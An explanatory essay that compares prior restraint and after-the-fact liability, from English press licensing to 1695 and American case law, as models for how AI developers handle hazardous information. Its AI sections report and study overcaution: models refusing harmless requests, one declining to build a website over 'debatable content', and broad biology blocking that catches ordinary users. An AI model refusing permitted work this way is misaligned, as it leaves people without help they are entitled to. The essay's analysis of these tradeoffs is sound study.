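# Prior restraint and after-the-fact liability as models for how AI handles hazardous information

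## What do prior restraint, liability and hazardous information mean?

Prior restraint and after-the-fact liability are two legal methods of controlling what people publish. Prior restraint uses an official rule or order to stop material before it comes out. After-the-fact liability lets people publish what they like, but they face punishment or have to pay damages if the material proves unlawful or harmful. England used prior restraint for printed matter until its licensing law expired in 1695, then relied on after-the-fact liability.

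Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a similar choice when a user asks for something that could help someone do harm. They can block the answer, or let the model answer and act later against people who misuse it. Developers do some of both, and they block most strictly in biology. Legal terms are older and more exact than those of AI safety, so this section starts with them.

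### Prior restraint and punishment afterwards

In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), the Yale law professor Thomas Emerson defined prior restraint as official restriction of speech or other expression "in advance of actual publication". He contrasted it with subsequent punishment, a penalty imposed after the communication has taken place.

Officials can restrain publication in two ways. Under licensing, nobody may publish anything without permission, so officials must review harmless texts as well as harmful ones. An injunction is a narrower restraint, in which a court orders a particular person not to publish and can punish disobedience as contempt. Kennedy (2022), in *Prior Restraints on Speech*, quotes a 1993 US Supreme Court definition of prior restraint that covers orders by administrators as well as judges and gives injunctions against speech as the classic example.

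Prior restraint and after-the-fact liability differ in method rather than in the content they cover. Emerson explained that American law may let a government punish a newspaper for printing something but forbid the government to screen the newspaper's copy for the same thing before publication. He admitted that the two methods overlap in practice, since fear of a later penalty can also keep a writer from publishing, but he thought their effects on free expression could still differ a good deal.

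The best-known statement of the difference is in William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), which defined the liberty of the press as the absence of "previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish their views, but a person who published something improper or illegal had to "take the consequence of his own temerity". Blackstone objected that licensing subjected every dispute in learning, religion and government to one man's prejudices, whereas a court punished only what a fair trial had found to be harmful. Borrowing another writer's comparison, he said that a man may keep poisons in his closet but may not sell them to the public as cordials.

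This liberty was limited. Blackstone accepted punishment for seditious and blasphemous publications, among others, and Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *William Blackstone* notes that kings had long used such charges to silence dissenters. Lawyers in the early United States also argued over whether he had described English law correctly and whether that law still applied after the change to a republic. His formula usefully defines the two methods, but it does not show that punishment after publication is mild.

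Two details in Blackstone's account of libel bear on AI answers. Telling one other person counted as publication, so an abusive private letter was as much a libel as a printed page. Truth was a defense in a civil suit but not in a criminal prosecution, where the court considered only the words' tendency to disturb the peace.

### Civil and criminal liability, negligence and strict liability

That last contrast reflects a general division of wrongs, which Blackstone sorted into private ones (civil injuries) and public ones (crimes). The state prosecutes crimes, which are typically punished by a fine or imprisonment, while the injured person sues over a civil injury, usually for money.

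Tort law is the part of civil law that deals with wrongful injuries to people and property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives it three purposes: it compensates the injured, deters harmful conduct, and can punish. Most of the money courts award is compensatory, meant to put the injured person back where they were before the injury. Courts can add punitive damages for especially bad behaviour.

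Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver looks at a phone instead of the road. The person suing has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, they have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection between the two was direct enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. This test is awkward to apply to information, because a published text usually leads to injury only when another person decides to act on it.

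Under strict liability, a defendant can owe damages however careful they were. In the most familiar case, a commercial seller must compensate a person injured by a defective product. One reason courts have given is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a customer can. Under both kinds of liability, the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters someone who is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the damages.

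### Hazardous information and dual-use information

Hazardous information is true, whereas most disputes about harmful speech concern falsehoods, insults or incitement. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left out false information, such as a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because the ways it does damage are often obvious.

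Bostrom separated several forms that the hazard can take:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be enough to set a capable team to work.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has a great many options to search through, and a discussion that picks out the most potent of them does part of the searching.

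The attention hazard weakens a common defence of publication, that anyone could find the material anyway. But Bostrom saw a danger in suppression too, since an adversary who notices that someone is trying to hide a secret may conclude that it is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so his paper alone is not enough to base a policy on.

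Policy needs a distinction between "hazard" and "risk" that Bostrom does not make. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, whereas risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A text can be hazardous and still carry little risk if hardly anyone could use it or the damage would be small.

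Much hazardous information is also useful. The WHO calls knowledge, methods and products from peaceful, legitimate research "dual-use" if someone could turn them to harmful ends. Flu vaccine is a harmless example of how growing a virus can help protect people from it. According to the CDC's *How Influenza (Flu) Vaccines Are Made*, manufacturers using the most common method, which is more than 70 years old, inject a vaccine virus into fertilized hens' eggs, leave it for several days to multiply, and harvest the fluid. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same point about live vaccines and adds the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

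It is often hard to infer someone's purpose from the subject of their question. A narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", covers work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification, but deciding what belongs in it takes judgement. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) reports that many researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits. Officials, journal editors and AI companies therefore have to sort this material without an agreed scale.

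### How a language model comes to refuse

In a refusal, a model declines to give all or part of an answer. Some refusals happen because the model can't answer, such as when it lacks a tool or the facts are too recent for it to know. The refusals that matter for hazardous information are those where the model could answer but its developer has decided it should not.

That decision starts as a written policy on what the developer permits, which training then builds into the model. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two usual steps. Developers first show the model example requests with ideal responses. Human reviewers or other models then compare pairs of responses to the same request, and training adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. For safety, many of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal.

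The method is also known to make models refuse some harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of the training examples that come to set off a refusal. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to react to both, so it later refuses harmless requests with similar wording.

Many developers add a second layer outside the model. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges to fall in a restricted category. For Claude Fable 5, launched in 2026, Anthropic wrote rules separating restricted from permitted biology, produced training examples from them, and trained the classifier on those examples. When the classifier flags something, the system passes the request to a less capable model. This is called a fallback, and the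 user sees a notice that the model has changed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The last layer works after the fact, when a developer that finds a user breaking its rules can close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. On those numbers, about 3% of appeals succeeded. The error rate across all bans is unknown, because there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans. Like liability, a ban comes after the act, but the company judges the case itself and the penalty is loss of access.

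El Touny regards some refusals as censorship. Microsoft's Copilot would not summarise published reports on the use of AI in the Gaza war, while three rival chatbots did. But a company's refusal is not a prior restraint in the legal sense, which comes from an official, even when it keeps the same information from the reader.

### The two errors

Any system that tries to separate harmful requests from harmless ones can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or answer a harmful one (a false negative).

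Institutions choose to weigh the two kinds of error differently. Blackstone wrote of criminal law that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Anthropic leaned the other way when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because a single misuse could be catastrophic.

Making a given classifier stricter reduces compliance with harmful requests but increases refusal of harmless ones. Across different models, though, more refusal does not necessarily mean more safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both errors in 21 language models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless requests and still complied with about 12% of harmful ones. Another declined to build a website because it would feature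 "debatable content". Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, but the result suggests that much over-refusal provides no protection.

People can also disagree about which requests are innocent. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a tenant who wants help getting around a housing policy that discriminates against families. The usual tests count a refusal as false only when the request is safe. This request involves breaking a rule, so refusing it would not count as a mistake under those tests. Whether refusing is a mistake depends on whether the rule deserves to be enforced.

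### One request under three systems

Suppose a technician at a vaccine company wants a clear written guide to growing flu virus in eggs.

Under licensing, anyone who writes such a guide submits the manuscript to an official, who decides whether to allow it before any reader sees it. The official has to predict the guide's effects from the text and perhaps the author's reputation. If the official wrongly refuses, the author loses the work, and the guide never reaches the technician or its other readers, most of whom never learn that it existed. The loss from a wrong approval falls on the people a misuser later hurts.

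Now the technician asks Fable 5 instead. An automated classifier immediately decides whether to block the request, based on its wording, the rest of the conversation and any attached files. It can't verify the technician's job, and a malicious user could type the same job description. Anthropic lists virology among the subjects likely to trigger a fallback to a weaker model, so the classifier may well block the request. The weaker model then answers, unless its own safeguards also step in, and the technician can reword the question or send Anthropic a complaint. The burden of a mistaken block falls on the innocent user and includes a small financial cost. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before any output, saying that this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If the classifier mistakenly allows a dangerous request, the harm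 falls on strangers, as it does under licensing.

Under liability alone, the technician gets the guide and makes vaccine. A court gets involved only if someone else uses the guide to injure people and a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges. By then the judge or jury can look at what actually happened, including who was hurt, what the publisher knew, and whether the guide made any difference. They can still make mistakes, either by leaving victims with their losses or by holding the publisher responsible for another person's crime, which gives other publishers a reason to hold back similar guides. Even a correct verdict comes after the injury. That delay is ordinary when one person is harmed, and money can repair some of the harm, but the damages after an epidemic could exceed everything a publisher or an AI company owns.

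## How did press licensing work in England, and why did it end in 1695?

English governments licensed printing, with some gaps, for more than a century before 1695, and they depended on a London guild to do it. Officials wanted to stop seditious and heretical books, the guild wanted to stop rival printers, and each used its powers to help the other. Resentment of this arrangement did much to end licensing.

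### From the Star Chamber to the Licensing Act

The guild was the Stationers' Company, which brought together London's printers, booksellers and bookbinders and received a royal charter in 1557. A 1566 decree from the Star Chamber, a royal court of privy councillors and judges that sat without a jury, formalized the company's partnership with the state. Another decree, in 1586, confined printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge.

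The Star Chamber's decree of 1637 became the model for later law. According to *Liberating the Press*, Kazan's (2023) master's thesis on the end of licensing, the decree made it an offence to print, import or sell seditious, schismatical or offensive books. Every printed work needed both a licence and an entry in the Company's register. The decree allowed only twenty master printers and fixed how many presses, journeymen and apprentices each could have.

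Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and licensing collapsed along with the court. Pamphlets multiplied, many of them hostile to Parliament. In June 1643 Parliament reintroduced licensing under its own control, ordering that nobody could print a book, pamphlet or paper until one of its licensers had approved it. The Stationers' Company regained its register and its powers of search.

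When the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament's wartime orders lost their force because no king had agreed to them. Charles II fell back on his royal powers. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, points out that these powers let the king ban a particular text or punish its makers after publication, but gave officials no general way to check texts before they were printed. Charles wanted such a check, and told the Commons through a minister that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the recent rebellion.

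Parliament responded with the Licensing Act, which Treadwell dates from 10 June 1662 in *The stationers and the printing acts*. The Act kept the substance of the 1637 decree but had milder penalties and Parliament's authority. One of its few new features was a sunset clause, under which it would expire after two years unless Parliament renewed it.

### Getting a book into print

A publisher with a new manuscript first had to find the right licenser, who depended on the subject.

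| Subject | Licenser |
|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or one of the senior judges |
| History and affairs of state | A principal secretary of state |
| Heraldry | The Earl Marshal |
| Religion, medicine, philosophy, science and the arts | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |
| Books outside these classes | From 1663, the Surveyor of the Press |

Bishops and ministers had other duties, so deputies did much of the reading. The two universities kept their own licensing rights. The Royal Society, England's new scientific academy, could license its own works, and from 1687 the College of Physicians could too. Books published under a royal patent, an exclusive right to print a particular title or class of books, needed no licence.

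After obtaining the licence, the publisher entered the title in the Company's register. The book had to be printed in London, York, Oxford or Cambridge and carry the printer's name, and the licenser could also demand the author's name. The king's library and the two universities each received a copy.

Foreign books could enter only through London, unless a bishop gave special permission. Customs officers there had to hold each parcel until a member of the Stationers' Company and a scholar chosen by the bishops had inspected it.

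The register also protected members' exclusive right to print their titles, which mattered more to the Stationers than catching heretics. A member who entered a title could stop anyone else from printing it. The Company also held patents on most of the classical authors, so a scholar who wanted a Latin text often had to buy the Company's edition at the Company's price. In return for this protected market, the Company policed the trade. Its Master and Wardens could search members' premises, and royal messengers could search anyone's house on a warrant from the king or a secretary of state. Peers had more protection because Parliament's first attempt at the bill had failed over whether to exempt their houses.

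The search warrants were often general warrants, which gave no specific cause. One stationer, Francis Smith, claimed to have been imprisoned forty times in twenty-four years, including eighteen times under general warrants. Resistance sometimes worked. When Company searchers entered Richard Janeway's house looking for illicit almanacs, he had them arrested for trespass.

### Roger L'Estrange and the problem of enforcement

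In a 1663 tract, the royalist pamphleteer Roger L'Estrange gave seven reasons for not trusting the Stationers' Company, the book trade's guild, to police the trade. His best evidence was that no bookseller had paid a fine and only one had been prosecuted, despite all the seditious printing since the king's return. He proposed six independent surveyors, but the government appointed only L'Estrange himself and also made him a licenser.

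L'Estrange believed that authors were "the Fountain of our Troubles", and he recommended penalties including mutilation and death for the worst offences. He also wanted fewer printers, because he thought a printer without lawful work would print treason rather than starve. As Surveyor, he relied on informers in the trade to find secret presses, and his persistence earned him the nickname "Bloodhound of the Press". He could be fussy as a licenser. When he reviewed a draft almanac by the astrologer William Lilly, he removed a remark that comets foretold the fall of kings and tyrants.

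Even so, most books seem to have evaded licensing. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 of the 491 items then known to survive from 1668 and found that only 52, about 11%, carried any form of the licence the Act required. Kazan adds that even in royalist Oxford fewer than half the items had one. These figures cover only one year and probably overstate the lawbreaking a little, since some works were exempt, but there could not plausibly have been enough exemptions for the Act to have been generally obeyed.

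Licensing had several problems. The licensers received no official pay and often did not read submissions to the end. Edmund Bohun, a licenser in the 1690s, complained of reading six or eight hours a day just to keep up. Writers of topical pamphlets could not wait for a licenser's approval, even when their work was harmless. Barnard, in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain Volume 4*, describes Company officials who impounded illegal books and then sold them. He judges that censorship over the whole period was "ad hoc, inconsistent, opportunistic and usually ineffective".

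To call licensing ineffective is to assume that its enforcers were trying to stop every unlicensed book, which some historians doubt. Treadwell, followed by Kazan, argues that the government never meant to license everything and used a missing licence as a convenient charge against books it disliked for other reasons. Reutcke (2020), in *'Very Knaves Besides'*, reaches a similar conclusion from London's illegal Catholic book trade. The Company, L'Estrange and the Bishop of London each used the Act for their own purposes, and at times they informally tolerated Catholic printers. Reutcke suggests that this flexibility was one reason Parliament kept renewing the Act. Printers therefore worked under a law that nearly everyone broke and that officials could enforce whenever they chose.

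Restricting presses worked much better than reviewing manuscripts. No press opened outside the four permitted towns until the Act expired. Presses were heavy and noisy and needed trained workers and a supply of paper, so officials could find them far more easily than they could judge a year's worth of books.

The Licensing Act was out of force from 1679 to 1685, and those years are the nearest thing to a test of what licensing itself added. The Act ran out during a crisis over the succession, when the Whigs, who were trying to keep the king's Catholic brother James off the throne, relied on pamphlets and had no wish to renew it. There were twenty-three titles in the press by March 1681, but only four periodicals by August 1684. Charles II had reduced the number through trials, proclamations and loyal propaganda. This is not a clean test, because a royal proclamation of 1680 had ordered the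 suppression of unlicensed newsbooks and so kept some prior restraint in place, but it does show that a determined government could quieten the press without the Act.

Nearly all of this effort went into suppressing sedition and heresy and protecting the Stationers' property. Medical and scientific books needed a licence too, but the licenser was usually a bishop's deputy looking for threats to church and state. Nobody screened chemistry books for recipes a poisoner might use. The 1668 figures therefore show how hard it is to screen a whole nation's printing for bad opinions, but they are very weak evidence about whether a narrow ban on a few technical details would have worked.

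### Milton's arguments

The most famous attack on licensing, John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), came long before the Act of 1662. Milton supported Parliament in the civil war, but he had published unlicensed tracts in favour of divorce, and petitioners had cited them as proof that the country needed licensing again. He wrote *Areopagitica* as a speech to Parliament against the order of 1643, and published it without a licence too. He opposed the order's licensing rules but did not challenge the part that protected each publisher's copy.

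Milton began with history. Greece and Rome sometimes burned books and punished their authors, but only after publication. He said the popes and the Inquisition invented licensing in advance. This argument suited a Protestant Parliament, though the origins of licensing do not show that it is a bad rule.

Milton next argued that licensing was futile and "conduces nothing to the end for which it was fram'd". He pointed out that bad ideas also spread by word of mouth and that people pick up bad manners from songs, dances and company, so a government that wanted to protect morals by controlling print would have to regulate every pastime as well. He also thought it pointless to shield the ignorant from heretical books that mostly learned people read.

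Milton also doubted that the state could find fit censors. To judge books before publication, a licenser would need to be more learned than most authors. A person like that would hate spending his days reading other people's manuscripts, so the work would fall to the ignorant, the careless or the corruptible.

Milton saw licensing as an insult to learning. A scholar who had worked for years on a book had to take it to an official, perhaps much younger and less well read, like a schoolboy showing an exercise to his tutor. If the author thought of an improvement while the book was at the press, he had to get permission again. Milton expected this to discourage serious writers.

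Milton's best-known argument is that truth will beat falsehood in an open contest, even with "all the windes of doctrin" let loose. He also argued that people come to hold a belief properly by testing it against rival beliefs, so even a false book is useful. Censorship, in his view, keeps opinion fixed at what the licensers already believe.

The last of these arguments does not apply to dangerous instructions. Readers can compare two sermons on the Trinity and reject the worse one, but a working method for poisoning a well can't be refuted. Milton's complaints about the censor and the burden on scholars still apply. An official who can't tell a dangerous manuscript from a useful one will misjudge medical manuscripts as well as theological ones.

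In *Areopagitica*, Milton argued that the state should punish harmful books after publication instead of licensing books beforehand. He proposed that every book carry the name of its printer, and preferably its author. If a book then proved mischievous or libellous, he thought "the fire and the executioner" would be the most effective remedy. He did not extend toleration to Catholic works, and he later served as a licenser himself.

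Parliament kept the order, but over the next fifty years opponents of licensing reused Milton's arguments so freely that one pamphlet of 1693 was little more than an abridged *Areopagitica* with new examples.

### How the Act came to lapse

Because of the sunset clause, defenders of licensing had to win Parliament's support again each time the Act ran out. Parliament renewed it in 1664 and 1665, let it lapse in 1679, and revived it in 1685 under James II. James had Catholic books printed in large numbers and used the Act to suppress Protestant replies, which greatly damaged the case for licensing. After the revolution of 1688 drove him out, many people associated licensing with his rule.

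In January 1693 Parliament discovered that Bohun had licensed a pamphlet claiming that William and Mary held the throne by conquest, a doctrine that both Houses condemned as subversive. Parliament had the pamphlet burned and asked for Bohun's dismissal. He had recently made the main argument for prior restraint in a defence of licensing, writing that by the time the courts punish seditious papers, the papers will "have done a great part of the Mischief intended by them". Parliament now had an example of a dangerous paper that the censor had approved.

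The Commons still voted 99 to 80 that February for a bill that included renewal, though only for a year and then to the end of the next session. Some of the Lords proposed a compromise under which a book could appear without a licence if it named its author and printer. When the House of Lords rejected this, these peers protested that the Act left learning to the will of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant, Licenser". They also objected to searches of peers' houses.

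Edward Clarke, MP for Taunton and a close friend of the philosopher John Locke, was one of the Act's leading opponents in the Commons. In the winter of 1694–95 Locke wrote a long memorandum against the Act, much of it about the price and quality of books. He called the Stationers a "lazy, ignorant Company" whose monopoly gave English scholars badly printed classics at excessive prices. He thought it absurd for any living person to own the works of authors who had died before printing existed, and suggested limiting a publisher's rights in newer books to perhaps 50 or 70 years.

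Locke did make a general argument for liberty. He objected that nobody could know in advance what an official might find "heretical" or "offensive", and asked whether the claim that the earth moves might one day count. He thought a man should be free to print whatever he was free to say aloud, and should answer for it afterwards if it broke the law. To make that possible, he proposed that every book carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would be liable as if he were the author unless he could produce the person who had supplied the text.

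On 11 February 1695 the Commons rejected renewal without a formal vote. The same day they set up a committee, with Clarke a leading member, to draft a replacement law. The Lords put the old Act back into a general bill for continuing expiring laws. On 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing, for Clarke to take to the Lords. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired when the session ended on 3 May. Clarke's bill, still in committee, also lapsed.

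### Was it a victory for principle?

The nineteenth-century historian Thomas Macaulay wrote that the end of licensing did more for liberty and civilisation than Magna Carta or the Bill of Rights. He also noticed that the people who ended it had said little about liberty. He complained that their objections to licensing all "relate to matters of detail".

The eighteen reasons support his view, since at least ten of them are about trade. The Act gave the Stationers control of the classics, confined foreign books to the port of London, limited the number of workmen in the trade, and forced master printers to take on journeymen they had no work for. It also exposed bookbinders to heavy fines for handling pirated books, even though they had no way of knowing which books were pirated.

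Several other complaints were mocking criticisms of the Act's drafting. A customs officer could lose his post for opening a packet of books before the inspectors arrived, but he could not know a packet held books until he opened it. The Act set no deadline for the inspectors, so an importer's stock, "if wet, may rot and perish" before they came. A smith who made ironwork for a press without telling the Stationers faced a £5 penalty, even if he did not know what the iron was for. The final complaint was that one printer, John Streater, was personally exempt from the whole Act.

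Only a few of the reasons concern censorship. The first is that the Act had failed and that courts could punish sedition under common law without it. The ninth is that licensers could charge what they liked, because the Act set no fee. The fifteenth is that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the term, so attacks on Catholicism would have counted as offensive under King James. Two more are objections to the house searches and to the judges' freedom to choose almost any punishment short of death or maiming. None of them is that the state has no right to inspect books before publication.

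Clarke's replacement bill might show whether its sponsors opposed all licensing, but historians disagree about what it said. Deazley (2008) says in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* that the bill kept compulsory licensing for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state. Kazan says it had none, and quotes a letter in which Clarke and an ally promised Locke "absolute Liberty" to print anything lawful to speak. The letter is good evidence of what the two men wanted Locke to believe, but not proof of what a working draft contained.

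Macaulay may still have read too much into the silence. The Commons wrote their reasons to persuade the House of Lords, where the bishops sat, and a list of practical absurdities was more likely to persuade them than arguments about freedom. Members had also been hearing versions of Milton's arguments for half a century. Kazan argues that these arguments succeeded in 1695 because the political economy had changed. Since the revolution, courts and politicians had turned against royal grants of monopoly. The government was also borrowing heavily from the public, partly through the new Bank of England, and investors wanted printed news. The eighteen reasons include much about monopoly but do not mention public credit, so the public credit half of Kazan's explanation rests mainly on timing.

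Party politics probably also helped end licensing. An Act of December 1694 required a general election at least every three years, and any MP could imagine a licenser from the other party suppressing his side's pamphlets. The government also had less need to check texts before publication because it could punish printers for treason afterwards. In 1693 it tried the printer William Anderton over two pamphlets supporting the exiled James II. The court ruled that printing could be an act of treason, and Anderton was executed.

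### What replaced licensing

The change was easiest to see in newspapers. At the start of 1695 England had one, the official *London Gazette*. By the end of the year the *Flying Post*, the *Post Boy* and the *Post Man* were in wide circulation, and by 1704 newspapers were selling about 44,000 copies a week. The number of presses in London rose from about 50 to 150 in ten years. A printer set up in Bristol within weeks of the lapse, and others soon followed in Shrewsbury and Exeter. Frequent elections and a long war would have increased the demand for news in any case, but the new provincial presses would have been illegal before the Act expired.

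The government still treated criticism of it as punishable after licensing lapsed. Within weeks, the Lords Justices, who were governing while the king was abroad, declared that seditious libel was still a crime at common law. In practice, seditious libel meant publishing something, true or not, that brought the government into disrepute. Secretaries of state kept issuing warrants to arrest suspects and seize papers, a practice the courts did not finally condemn until 1765. Parliament treated unauthorised reports of its debates as a breach of privilege and could lock up the printer.

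Deazley describes fifteen years of sporadic enforcement, in which ministers seldom acted unless Parliament pressed them or a critic was especially hostile or persistent. The official who was supposed to watch the press could not keep up with the number of papers. But prosecutions could be harsh. In 1703 Daniel Defoe went to the pillory and to prison for a satire on religious intolerance. Until Parliament changed the practice in 1792, judges generally let jurors decide only whether the defendant had published the words and what they referred to, and decided for themselves whether the words were libellous.

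In *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704), Defoe preferred punishment after publication to licensing. He considered irreligious and scandalous books a disgrace and wanted the press regulated, but he warned that a general stop on the press would cause learning to decay. He also feared that a licenser would serve whichever party was in power. Defoe later wrote for the minister Robert Harley, who managed the press with paid propaganda and selective prosecution.

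Many politicians wanted licensing back. Deazley counts twelve attempts to regulate the press by statute in the ten years after the Commons refused renewal, beginning with Clarke's own bill. Only one succeeded, and it dealt with blasphemy alone. The Stationers, who had lost their protection against piracy, lobbied for a new law and eventually got the Statute of Anne in 1710, under which copyright no longer depended on a censor's approval. It gave authors, and the publishers who bought their work, an exclusive right to print a new book for fourteen years, and for another fourteen if the author was still alive.

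In 1712 Parliament imposed a stamp duty on newspapers of a halfpenny or a penny a copy, with a further tax on each advertisement. The duty raised prices and drove some papers out of business, and it lasted until 1855. It restrained the press without officials having to read the papers, since it applied to all of them whatever their opinions. It fell hardest on the cheap papers that poorer people bought.

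By the 1760s England had gone seventy years without licensing books, and Blackstone could treat the absence of licensing as a principle. In a footnote to his *Commentaries*, he traced licensing from the Star Chamber to the Act of 1662, mentioned the government's attempts to revive it, and credited Parliament's resistance with making the press properly free. His account omitted the customs officers and the price of Latin texts. American lawyers took up his rule against previous restraints, as the next section describes.

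English law did not apply that principle to the theatre. An Act of 1737 required companies to submit new plays to the Lord Chamberlain, an officer of the royal household, before performing them, and Parliament did not abolish the system until 1968. Until then, a playwright could legally print a play that theatres were barred from performing. George Bernard Shaw published *Mrs Warren's Profession*, his play about a brothel-keeper, in 1898, but the Lord Chamberlain's office refused to license it for public performance until 1924.

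## Why is a ban before publication thought worse than a penalty after it?

American courts gave Blackstone's rule against previous restraints more force than it had in England. Parliament could have brought licensing back at any time, but the US Constitution binds the legislature too. American judges usually justify the rule by how censors work in practice. Critics reply that this reasoning applies to licensing but not to a court order against a single publication.

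### Emerson's case against licensing

Emerson's 1955 article is the standard account of why licensing is worse than later punishment. Emerson's first point is that licensing covers more material. A prosecutor looks at publications that someone has complained about, whereas a licenser has to inspect everything before it is published. The licenser therefore makes more decisions and has more chances to refuse something by mistake.

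Licensing also causes delay. Even a work that the licenser eventually approves may come out too late to matter or to sell.

Refusing a licence is also easier than prosecuting. A prosecutor has to commit time, money and staff, and may hesitate over the trouble a trial will cause the accused. A licenser can suppress a work by "a simple stroke of the pen", and the author then has to challenge the decision. The author also has weaker protections than a criminal defendant, who has a presumption of innocence, strict rules of evidence and usually a jury. One official decides on the licence, and courts reviewing that decision tend to defer to official expertise.

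Trials attract publicity, but officials often refuse licences informally, so the public may never learn what they stopped or why. Emerson conceded that secrecy has some advantages, since a prosecution for obscenity can win a book far more readers. Bostrom calls the same problem an "attention hazard", meaning that drawing attention to information can make it more dangerous.

Emerson thought the censor's incentives were perhaps the most important factor. A censor's career depends on finding things to suppress, and he hears more from people who want suppression than from the scattered public who would lose by it. Emerson concluded that licensing nearly always ends in "stupid, unnecessary, and extreme suppression". He gave examples but admitted that nobody seemed to have adequately studied how censors think. The English record is mixed, since L'Estrange was fussy but many other licensers were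 careless. Parliament's demand for Bohun's dismissal suggests a simpler incentive, that a licenser gets blamed for a bad book he passes but hardly ever for a good one he refuses.

Emerson also considered two points in favour of licensing. The first is that a licence assures a publisher that the work is safe to sell. Some publishers preferred licensing for this reason, and the American film and comic book industries had set up private censorship partly to get the same assurance. Emerson answered that licensing may suit cautious publishers but still leave the public with less to read, and that bolder writers would rather take the risk. The second is that licensing is easier to enforce, since a prosecutor has to prove only that the publisher had no licence, not that the work did any harm. Emerson saw this as a danger to free expression, but it is what a government wants if the material really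 is dangerous.

He conceded that severe punishments, ruthlessly enforced, could obstruct legitimate speech more than licensing does, particularly in a repressive state. His conclusion applied to open societies, where governments rarely enforce such punishments fully for long.

### From licensers to judges

Emerson's list describes officials who review work before it appears, but the leading American case was about a judge's order. In the autumn of 1927 a Minneapolis weekly, the *Saturday Press*, published nine issues claiming that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging while the police chief took part in graft. Gangsters shot one of its publishers after the first issue. The paper also accused the county attorney of knowing about the rackets and failing to act, and he went to court to close it down.

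A 1925 Minnesota law treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The state did not have to prove that the stories were false. To escape an injunction, the publisher had to prove that they were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends. In one case under the law, the judge permanently banned the defendants from publishing any newspaper of that kind, and anyone who disobeyed could face a year in jail. Minnesota's highest court defended the law by arguing that ordinary libel prosecutions did not suppress scandal efficiently.

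In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the law as applied to accusations against public officials. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that making a publisher satisfy a judge in this way was "of the essence of censorship". Officials the paper had wronged could sue for libel. The dissenters objected that nobody had to submit anything for approval, and that the order only punished the publisher if he printed more scandal. Emerson agreed that this was technically true, but a publisher who could be jailed without a jury, on one judge's reading of a vague order, would have to clear doubtful stories with that judge first.

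Hughes did not make the rule absolute. He said nobody would question a government's power to stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops" in wartime. He also made exceptions for obscenity and for incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government. Emerson thought the wartime exception had obvious weight but complained that Hughes never explained the others. After all, sedition was one of the main things that English licensers had tried to suppress. Meyerson (2001), in *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota*, calls the decision both a major step towards free expression and a missed opportunity.

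The troopship example is the closest of the three to hazardous information. A sailing date is true, specific, and useful to an enemy, and readers can't make it less useful by arguing against it. If a submarine sinks the ship, punishing the editor will not bring back the soldiers.

### Is an injunction really as bad as licensing?

Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor, gave the best-known defence of treating injunctions like licensing. He said that a criminal statute chills speech, while a prior restraint freezes it. A writer who fears prosecution can weigh the risk of punishment, since the prosecutor may not bring charges and a jury may acquit. A writer named in an injunction can expect punishment for disobeying it. The Supreme Court used Bickel's contrast in 1976, when it overturned an order that had stopped Nebraska newspapers from reporting a murder suspect's confession. It added that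 the freeze might be temporary.

American law makes injunctions harder to defy in another way. People who break a criminal law can argue at trial that the law is unconstitutional, but people who disobey an injunction usually can't make that argument about the injunction. In 1963 an Alabama judge ordered Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders not to march in Birmingham without a permit. They marched anyway, and in 1967 the Supreme Court upheld their punishment for contempt without deciding whether the order was constitutional. Two years later the Court overturned one marcher's conviction under the permit law that the order was based on.

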